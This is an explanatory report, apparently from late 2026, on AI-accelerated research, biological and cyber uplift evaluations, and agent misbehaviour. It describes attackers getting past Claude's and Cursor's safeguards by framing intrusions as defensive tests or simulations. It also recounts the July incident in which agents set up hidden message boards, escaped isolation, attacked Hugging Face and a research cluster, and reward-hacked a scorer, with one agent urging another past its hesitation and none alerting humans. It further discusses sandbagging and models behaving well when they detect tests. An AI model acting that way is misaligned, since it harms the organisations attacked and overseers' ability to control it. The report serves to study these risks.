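| Overall progress is 3 times the old rate | 4x | 16x |
| AI caused only 80% of the doubling | 2.2x | 4.8x |
| Hardware supplied 57% of earlier progress, as in the trends that Google DeepMind cites | 3.3x | 11x |
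| Labour has a weight of two thirds | 2.5x | 4x |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 2.5x | 16x |
| AI also halves the computing power that each experiment needs | 2.5x | 3.1x |

The last row deserves more attention than it gets in the argument. Models are good at making code run faster, and faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. An apparently huge gain in labour could therefore be a moderate gain combined with better use of hardware.

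The formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. If researchers eventually end up waiting for chips, no speed-up of their work would double progress, and the doubling would have to come from something else, such as a better choice of experiments. The calculation also treats points on Anthropic's index as a steady measure of combined progress in software and hardware. If Anthropic's models have improved more on benchmarks than in general, *a* is too high from the start.

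So the figure of ten is uncertain, and Cotra says that a much higher or lower one is plausible. Her qualitative point is better supported, because in every row labour speeds up by more than overall progress does, and even the lowest estimate requires researchers to work about twice as fast.

She defines a tenfold speed-up of labour as something like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, with everything from reading to meetings going ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same definition in April, and called even a fourfold speed-up at Anthropic "very unlikely" at the time.

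### Other measures of AI's help

Anthropic's employees give a number close to Cotra's. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had said about half that for Mythos 5. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but METR rightly treats the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into such answers, and someone who finishes a task 12 times faster may then wait a week for a training run.

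A broader survey that METR (2026) published in May gave much lower figures. Participants estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast, which suggests that speed is a poor guide to value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. Most participants, however, would not have had Anthropic's newest models.

The volume of code suggests a speed-up somewhere in between. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated what the increase would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as fast. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and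 longer or sloppier code would weaken the result.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how R&D work is divided between people and AI. It rates each area from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. By August 2026, 26% of the measured work was at AL4, up from under 1% in February, and no area had reached AL5. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work.

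These shares offer a rough check on the tenfold figure. If the 26% had taken no human time and everything else had gone at its old speed, labour would have become only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For a tenfold speed-up, the other 74% would have to go at least 7.4 times as fast, which is a lot for work that people still lead. The check doesn't rule out tenfold, because the index rose quickly and the comparison is between August and October, but it makes the lower rows of the table look more likely. Anthropic also recognises the risk in having AI systems grade work that AI did.

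### Evidence that the loop is weaker

The best scores across the industry don't show the acceleration we would expect if AI were doubling the pace of research everywhere. Epoch's index has risen at a steady rate since late 2024, and OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate. Progress may have accelerated only at Anthropic, or the company may have been catching up after a slow stretch. The public record isn't enough to fully determine which, because it leaves out Anthropic's newest models.

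Naam's reading of OpenAI's records also gives the slow view some support, since the agents finish many more long tasks than before but have become little more dependable. An agent that finishes a third of its long tasks can save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot, but it can't run a laboratory, because someone still has to check which tasks succeeded.

In August, Narayanan and Kapoor reported two case studies that tested this harder ability, and the researchers who had posed the questions rejected the agents' results. This is consistent with METR's account, because AI at Anthropic mostly helps people carry out their own ideas, and a model can do that well without being able to produce a paper that its supervisor would accept. The studies are more relevant to how far the loop can accelerate from here, since people's time will limit it as long as they have to choose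 the questions and judge the answers.

Computing power may be a firmer limit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the change, but that doesn't show that research can advance without growth in compute. Anthropic's doubling happened while its supply of chips was still expanding. No outside observer has seen what happens when AI's help grows but the supply of chips does not, and a software-only explosion would require progress to continue under those conditions.

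### What each side expects in 2027

On Cotra's calculation, AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice its old rate, because ideas keep getting harder to find while human teams grow only about as fast as before. If the first accelerated period raised the labour required from 6.3 to 10 times the old level, another like it would raise it to 16 times. If models stopped becoming more useful to researchers, progress would slow back toward its old rate.

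Accelerating further takes a much larger labour speed-up. In the same example, quadrupling that speed-up from 10 to 40 raises the overall pace from 2 times the old rate to about 3.7, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would then start to reduce that gain. The loop loses much of its gain at every step, so the dispute is about how quickly better models become more useful.

People who expect compounding think this is happening fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty. The employees' estimates doubled in a few months, which would be fast enough if they were accurate. Zvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Cotra's own naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence in that time. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. METR makes no such forecast, but it sees a substantial risk that further progress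 will bring faster acceleration.

Sceptics expect difficulty or cost to offset most of AI's help. Toby Ord forecasts that progress will slow appreciably from 2027. Participants in METR's survey also expected modest change. They put the value of AI's help at 2 times in March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, a 25% rise. On Cotra's assumptions, Anthropic could not sustain its doubled pace if its researchers gained no more than that.

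A second assessment in mid-2027 could distinguish between these views. If Anthropic's rate had risen to three or four times the old one without faster growth in computing power, compounding would be much harder to deny. A rate still near two would mean that AI's help was growing about as fast as research was getting harder, while a fall toward one would support the sceptics. Amodei's short waiting period could lower the figure slightly for unrelated reasons. More seriously, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a real acceleration could appear as a slowdown in the scores. Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help, and Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish them regularly, but no standard method for producing them exists yet.

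## Whether AI will help people build weapons and attack networks

Nearly every developer's safety framework covers biological or chemical weapons and cyberattack. People could attempt both with models that companies already sell, so neither scenario depends on AI research speeding itself up. People attack computer networks every day, so investigators can study what AI has added to real intrusions. But no biological attack with a frontier model's help is publicly known, so the evidence on biology comes from tests, one large laboratory trial and the companies' judgement.

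### Novices and expert teams

Someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience would need help with nearly every part of making a biological weapon, from understanding the literature to working out why an experiment had failed. That person would most likely try to copy an existing weapon. Helping such novices increases the number of people who could cause a disaster. A well-funded team of trained biologists can already do the laboratory work, but may lack a leading specialist's judgement, which it would need to design something new. Helping such a team increases how bad the disaster could be.

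Anthropic and OpenAI have separate thresholds for the two cases.

| Company | Help for people with basic training | Help for experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps them make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model can stand in for the rare specialist whom a team would need to develop and use a new weapon |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives them meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological agent with no human intervention |

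Anthropic defines CB-2 in terms of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world. OpenAI instead compares a new threat with the agents that American health authorities consider most dangerous, so a deadly new agent that did not spread might count as Critical at OpenAI but fall short of Anthropic's threshold.

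The companies agree more closely about novices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had some version of the novice threshold. They all required the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but these words have no agreed definitions. The Forum also pointed out that someone with the right information would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. An attack may therefore still be unlikely when a model crosses the threshold, though the model needs closer study and perhaps stronger safeguards.

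### Where the November models stand

The strongest models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released have passed the novice threshold, but both companies say none has reached the expert threshold.

| Model | Released | Help for novices | Help for experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1 | Below CB-2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Below CB-2 |
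| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | CB-1 | Below CB-2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | High | Below Critical |

Anthropic also treats Sonnet 5.5, which is not its strongest model, as having CB-1 capabilities. Developers sometimes treat a model as past a threshold only as a precaution. OpenAI says it has done this when it could not rule out the capability, even without direct evidence of it.

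The judgement about experts is harder, and Anthropic held its September conclusion on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2, it had teams use the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed.

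Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. It was very good at searching the literature and doing calculations, but poor at judging which details mattered. Anthropic and METR describe similarly weak judgement in AI research. This weakness is a reasonable ground for keeping the model below CB-2, because a team recruits a leading specialist mainly for judgement.

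thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this method will catch the decisive improvement before it happens. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, drew attention to how much the assessment depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such exercises are slow and small, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

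Anthropic also changed the threshold this year, from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. It is more precise, but it also makes the threshold harder to meet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the company's August Risk Report, its current models may give these attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new definition, so they might have crossed the old threshold.

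OpenAI's latest results show little change. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for Critical. He doubts that the models have reached Critical in biology, but isn't sure. OpenAI is also trying new tests. In one, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers, but 21 results are too few to measure small differences between models.

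An outside assessment also found no sudden jump. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra but did worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio's score leaves out questions the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows, not how much help an ordinary customer would get.

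In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. That wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended, and the case doesn't show that a weapon was close. But these users already had scientific training, so safeguards designed only to catch beginners would miss people like them.

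### The laboratory trial

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and one group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

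Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find the methods and choose the right materials themselves. Their five tasks together stood in for the work of producing a virus. The virus in the trial belonged to a family that doctors use to deliver gene therapies.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction.

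People with AI did somewhat better on easier measures. Of this group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of conventional statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. But it uses much more of the data than a comparison of only the nine people who finished the central tasks.

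One obstacle was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, though newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Other obstacles probably depend less on the model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of it. People who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

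The mid-2025 models in the trial did not clearly help novices finish the work, even though they already beat experts on written biology tests. So GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark score, though much higher than the experts', doesn't show how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### How a small uplift could compound

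A 1.4-fold uplift sounds modest, but making a weapon takes many steps. Suppose that a project has five steps, and that AI multiplies the chance of success at each one by u. If the steps are independent, it multiplies the chance of completing the project by

U = u⁵

The trial's estimate and the ends of its interval give very different results.

| Uplift at each step | Uplift over five steps |
| --- | --- |
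| 0.74 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 2.62 | 123 |

The trial found no significant difference, but its results, taken at face value, are compatible with AI making a novice about five times less likely to succeed, five times more likely, or more than a hundred times more likely. The trial therefore can't settle whether AI helps people build weapons.

But multiplying the average uplifts assumes that the steps are independent. In reality, people who complete one difficult task tend to be more capable or persistent, so they are more likely to complete the next one with or without AI. The trial's statistical model accounted for differences between people and estimated an uplift of only 1.32 over the three central tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Three independent steps with an uplift of 1.4 each would have given 2.7.

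Uplift is also limited because no success rate can exceed 100%. Without AI, 55.3% of participants managed to grow cells, so no help could have multiplied that rate by more than about 1.8. The highest figure, an uplift of 2.62 at all five steps, is possible only if a novice without AI had less than a 1% chance of completing the project. That could well be true of a real weapon, but it can't be true of a chain of fairly easy tasks.

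The extreme figures also depend on AI being equally helpful, or equally harmful, at every step. If its effect varied independently between steps, high and low values would partly cancel out. Treating each step as a separate draw from the trial's interval gives an overall range of roughly 1.3 to 21, instead of 0.2 to 123. AI may also be no help at all with one step, such as getting a controlled material. If almost everyone failed at that step, help with the other four would barely change how many people succeeded.

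These figures are multipliers, so the danger also depends on the starting chance of success and on how many people try. If one person has a one-in-a-million chance, multiplying it by five still leaves it very small. The increase would matter much more if thousands tried, which is why developers worry about novices even when each is likely to fail.

### A simulated attack on a company

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so tests of them can be much more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring it to taking full control. A human expert would need around two working days. The institute gives a model tools, a goal and a limited number of tokens, then counts how many steps it completes.

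| Model | When | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 9.8, or about 16 with ten times as many tokens | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |

In May the institute reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack more often. But with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

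The progress between the last two models looks sudden partly because the attack succeeds only if all 32 steps do. If every step had the same chance of success p, the chance of completing the attack would be p³². A model that finishes 30% of the time would need p to be about 96%. Raising p to 98% would let it finish about 52% of the time. Small gains in reliability at each step can therefore turn a model that never finishes into one that often does, even if its ability is improving smoothly.

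The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-protected company's because it had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. A complete run shows that a model can plan and carry out a long intrusion against weak defences, but not that it could stay hidden or keep going once somebody noticed it.

The institute also estimates models' 80% time horizons on cyber tasks. In late 2025 it thought they were doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to less than five months, and models it tested in the spring were ahead of that trend. Time horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year if they double every eight months, and more than fivefold if they double every five. A company that plans a two-year security programme around the slower rate could be badly behind before the programme ends.

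### What "Critical" means for Astra

In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical cyber model, able to find and exploit new flaws by itself in many well-defended systems. The rating applies to Astra with suitable tools and access, so an attacker who gets only a restricted version can't necessarily do the same.

More models have since reached the 'Critical' level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reached the same level later that month, as did the version of GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. Within three months, customers on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans could use a model with a rating that OpenAI had created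 for exceptional danger, though with safeguards in place.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concluded that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. This is a sensible planning assumption, but it overstates what attackers actually have because it ignores the safeguards on models. The strength of those safeguards now matters much more than whether a model has crossed the capability threshold.

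Anthropic's models are hard to place on the same scale because the company's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 found no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. The companies use different tests and definitions, so this finding does not prove that Opus 5.5 is a much weaker hacker than Astra. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calls it "odd, even now" to leave cyber risks out of the company's main threat models. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice.

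### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders may have the advantage because they can use the same models as attackers, often earlier. A software maker can search its own code for flaws before release, with full knowledge of how the program works. Each fix protects everyone who installs the update. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, repeated searches should eventually leave attackers with little to find.

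Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers some support for this. It worked with Anthropic throughout 2026, and one of its engineers says each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the same engineer says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Both can be true, because a better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed.

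Other findings suggest that many flaws remain undiscovered. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, although Mozilla had been using Claude to strengthen the browser all year. A defender who has checked everything with one model may still be vulnerable to an attacker using another.

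These results also need some caution, since most come from companies selling the models. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 publicly known flaws its models could find on their own. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points out that, according to a footnote in the announcement, the two models are roughly equal on the company's other cyber tests. If the training data included descriptions of the published flaws, finding them may also be easier than finding new ones.

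The argument that AI favors attackers is that finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Someone has to confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a fix that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it. AI can help with the first few stages, but it can't make a hospital restart its machines or replace a device whose maker has gone out of business. The update can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

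A simple relationship shows why speed matters. If people discover d flaws a month and each stays open for an average of T months, the number of known but unrepaired flaws settles at about

N = d × T

Suppose, with invented figures, that people find 100 flaws a month and repairs take three months to reach users. About 300 known flaws are then unrepaired at any time. If AI doubles the rate of discovery and nothing else changes, that number rises to 600. To keep it at 300, repairs would have to reach users in six weeks.

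According to CNA, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers, along with proposed repairs. These repairs save work, but maintainers still have to check each one, and the owners of many different kinds of machines then have to install it.

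The other 360 vulnerabilities were already known. Defenders may have fixed many of them in the latest version of the software, but a working attack on any of them still endangers anyone who hasn't updated. AI therefore helps attackers exploit old flaws as well as new ones, and an attacker who wants many victims may not need an unknown flaw.

On this evidence, defenders probably have the long-run advantage in software that a capable team maintains and updates automatically, such as a modern browser. Over the next few years, attackers probably have the advantage against old equipment and organisations that update slowly. Better models make well-maintained software safer and these slower targets more exposed, so an average across all software would hide the difference.

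### What real attacks have shown

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model it was working for a security firm on defensive tests.

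Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign and that people stepped in at only a few decision points. If the remaining 10–20% took the same human effort as before, a team could run roughly five to ten times as many operations. That multiple is probably too high, because the share of tasks AI performs is not the share of working time it saves. Claude's output also included some made-up login details and public information labeled as stolen secrets, so the attackers had to check it.

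The campaign is strong evidence that a capable group can hand most of an intrusion to an AI agent. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because state-backed hackers could have attacked the same organisations without AI, though more slowly or fewer of them. Outside researchers also criticised Anthropic for publishing few of the technical details they would need to check its account.

Attackers used a similar deception in August 2026. They got the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, to help attack seven companies by telling it that a break-in was only a simulation, Mediasat reports. Security professionals also ask agents to break into systems as a test, so the request alone often doesn't show whether the user has permission. A developer that blocks all such requests also takes a useful tool away from defenders.

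These cases support the forecast that AI makes intrusions cheaper and lets fewer people run more of them. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which had no human attacker behind it, is further evidence that frontier agents can get into a real company's systems. Neither the espionage campaign nor the August attacks are reported to have caused anything close to the mass deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. They also don't show that a beginner can now do an expert's work, because public accounts give too little detail about the August attackers' skill.

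The lack of a disaster so far is only mildly reassuring. The strongest models have been available for only a few months, and a group preparing to attack a power grid would have reason to stay quiet until it was ready. The known cases are the ones somebody caught, often because the attackers used a developer's own service, where the developer can watch for misuse. Developers can't see what people do with models they have downloaded and run on their own machines.

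## Whether models will act outside their instructions

In the espionage campaign and the August attacks, people chose the targets and used a model to reach them. Developers also describe a risk with no human attacker. In this scenario, a company uses a capable agent throughout its business to write code, run experiments and manage its computers. The agent takes an action that nobody authorised, such as weakening a safeguard or tampering with another model's training, and people don't notice or can't undo it in time.

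Models are most likely to act outside their instructions when used inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use of a model than from use inside the company. It considers reversible and irreversible damage separately. It also discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, so that no single result looks suspicious.

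### Why misalignment is hard to set a threshold for

OpenAI's framework for the new laws describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The term also covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks, though not at an expert's level, and deceives people only in narrow tests that push it to do so. A Tier 2 model performs at roughly an expert's level on long tasks and can reliably evade many methods of detection. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The framework covers internal models only in some cases, which is a significant gap because the model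 behind most of the July attack was never meant for release.

Anthropic has set a threshold for misalignment, but its August report relies on a chain of eight claims to show that the risk is acceptable. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably contain most of what remains.

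Anthropic bases its claim about unnoticed misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It judges that each alone makes severe misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely".

That step depends on how independent the four pieces of evidence are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of severe misalignment is 20% before considering the evidence, and that each piece is three times as likely to appear if the model is not severely misaligned as if it is. Four independent pieces would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four could mislead for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it detects signs of a test, they might count for no more than one piece,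 and the chance would still be about 8%.

A weapons threshold avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns what a model can do when somebody tries hard to use it. For misalignment, testers also need to know what the model will do when nobody asks it to misbehave. They can measure how well a model hides things by instructing it to hide something and seeing whether monitors catch it, but the result is little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

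The danger also depends on how the company uses the model. If N is the number of tasks it gives to agents, p is the chance that an agent attempts a seriously harmful unauthorised action on each task, and d is the chance that safeguards stop the attempt, the expected number of harmful actions is

E = N × p × (1 − d)

A new model that misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much work would take five times as many harmful actions, if the safeguards stayed the same. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic made a similar point about that model in April, saying it could be the company's best-aligned model and also the one whose failures were most dangerous, because people would give it more important work and supervise it less. A company therefore can't determine what rate of misbehavior is safe without knowing how widely it will use the model and how good its safeguards are.

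### The July intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents acting outside their instructions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents.

The behaviour had begun two months earlier, in ordinary training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent whose task depended on a file it couldn't reach. On 12 May the agent left a note in a shared system asking other agents for the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By late May an internal team had seen the messages and some forbidden internet access.

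On 27 June an alert led security staff to agents taking a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the route the agents had been using and, as a side effect, erased their messages. The leaders handling the response didn't understand the importance of the agents' message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had set up a new board by the next day.

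Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model ran roughly 95% of the agents in the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

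The agents assigned one another work, shared what they found and set up rules for vetoing risky steps, though they also interfered with each other's work. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR identified. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

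OpenAI did not notice the attack until 19 July, by which time agents had also gained full control of one of its own research clusters. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company realized it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. The damage was far below what OpenAI's safety framework calls severe, but the attack ran for about two days before the victim stopped it, and OpenAI took another six days to detect anything.

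Other developers have had incidents too. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. METR also cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute and says that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. Such cases need separate investigations, because an agent that attacks a real network after being told the target is a simulation may be following its instructions.

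### Higher scores, faulty tests or lasting aims

The July attack has three main explanations. The agents may have been trying to get a higher test score, the test may have been so badly set up that it misled them, or they may have had lasting aims of their own.

METR's evidence fits the first explanation best. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time and found that 97 showed an interest in the program that would score their work. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

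The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had reached its answer. Days before the attack, they could have submitted what they had and received full marks. The attack was still a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a reward in a way its designers did not intend, but it was driven by a rule that existed only in the agents' reasoning.

The kind of task matters too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that a model had solved before. Part of the difference may arise because an agent stuck on a hard task has more time to discover the board.

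OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. During the run, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and scoring code, and training reinforced this behaviour. This is more direct evidence of a cause than anything the agents wrote in July, although it comes from the company's own review.

The faulty test gave the agents the opportunity, but it doesn't explain why they took it. OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks, left them a shared system through which they could communicate, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. METR found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, although an earlier account by Fortune (2026) had said the AI didn't know it was hacking. METR saw no agent that took the attack for an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its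 task and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The first messages in May also came from routine tasks unrelated to hacking.

Some evidence suggests that agents had aims beyond their own scores. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks but might help the others. About a fifth of the 100 agents that METR analysed cited helping their peers or strengthening the group as a reason for joining. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gaining access and collecting credentials that might be useful to the group.

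The agents' behavior has a less alarming explanation. They seem to have been seeking scores as a group, and the faulty test gave them the opportunity. OpenAI trains some agents to work together and thinks that habit spread to settings where it had forbidden contact between agents. Many of the sacrifices were also meant to help other agents get past the scorer, and some volunteers believed they had already lost their own chance of passing. One important coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no link between the company's systems and the test.

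Agents also took direction from one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because a step would harm real infrastructure without permission. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Agents rarely showed restraint, though one refused to take part and another vetoed an email to a real researcher. METR scanned about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent alerted anyone.

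METR's work can't rule out lasting aims. It did not study how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions, or their attack on OpenAI's systems in the following week. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to ask whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and whether the planned fixes address the cause. Experiments could also help to separate the three explanations:

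| Explanation | What it predicts | A useful experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeking a higher score | Misbehaviour is concentrated on tasks the model can't solve honestly | Give full marks for reporting that a task is impossible |
| A faulty test | Agents misunderstand what they are allowed to do | State the limits clearly, then count attempts as well as successes |
| Lasting aims | Agents keep seeking access when it can't affect their score | Tell agents that scoring is over, and watch what they do across unrelated tasks |

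METR could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the experiments most likely to settle the dispute.

The right remedy depends on why agents misbehave. If they do it to raise their scores, developers can improve the scoring and reward honest failure. If they have aims that persist when no score is at stake, those changes might only make them behave better in tests.

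### A familiar kind of security failure

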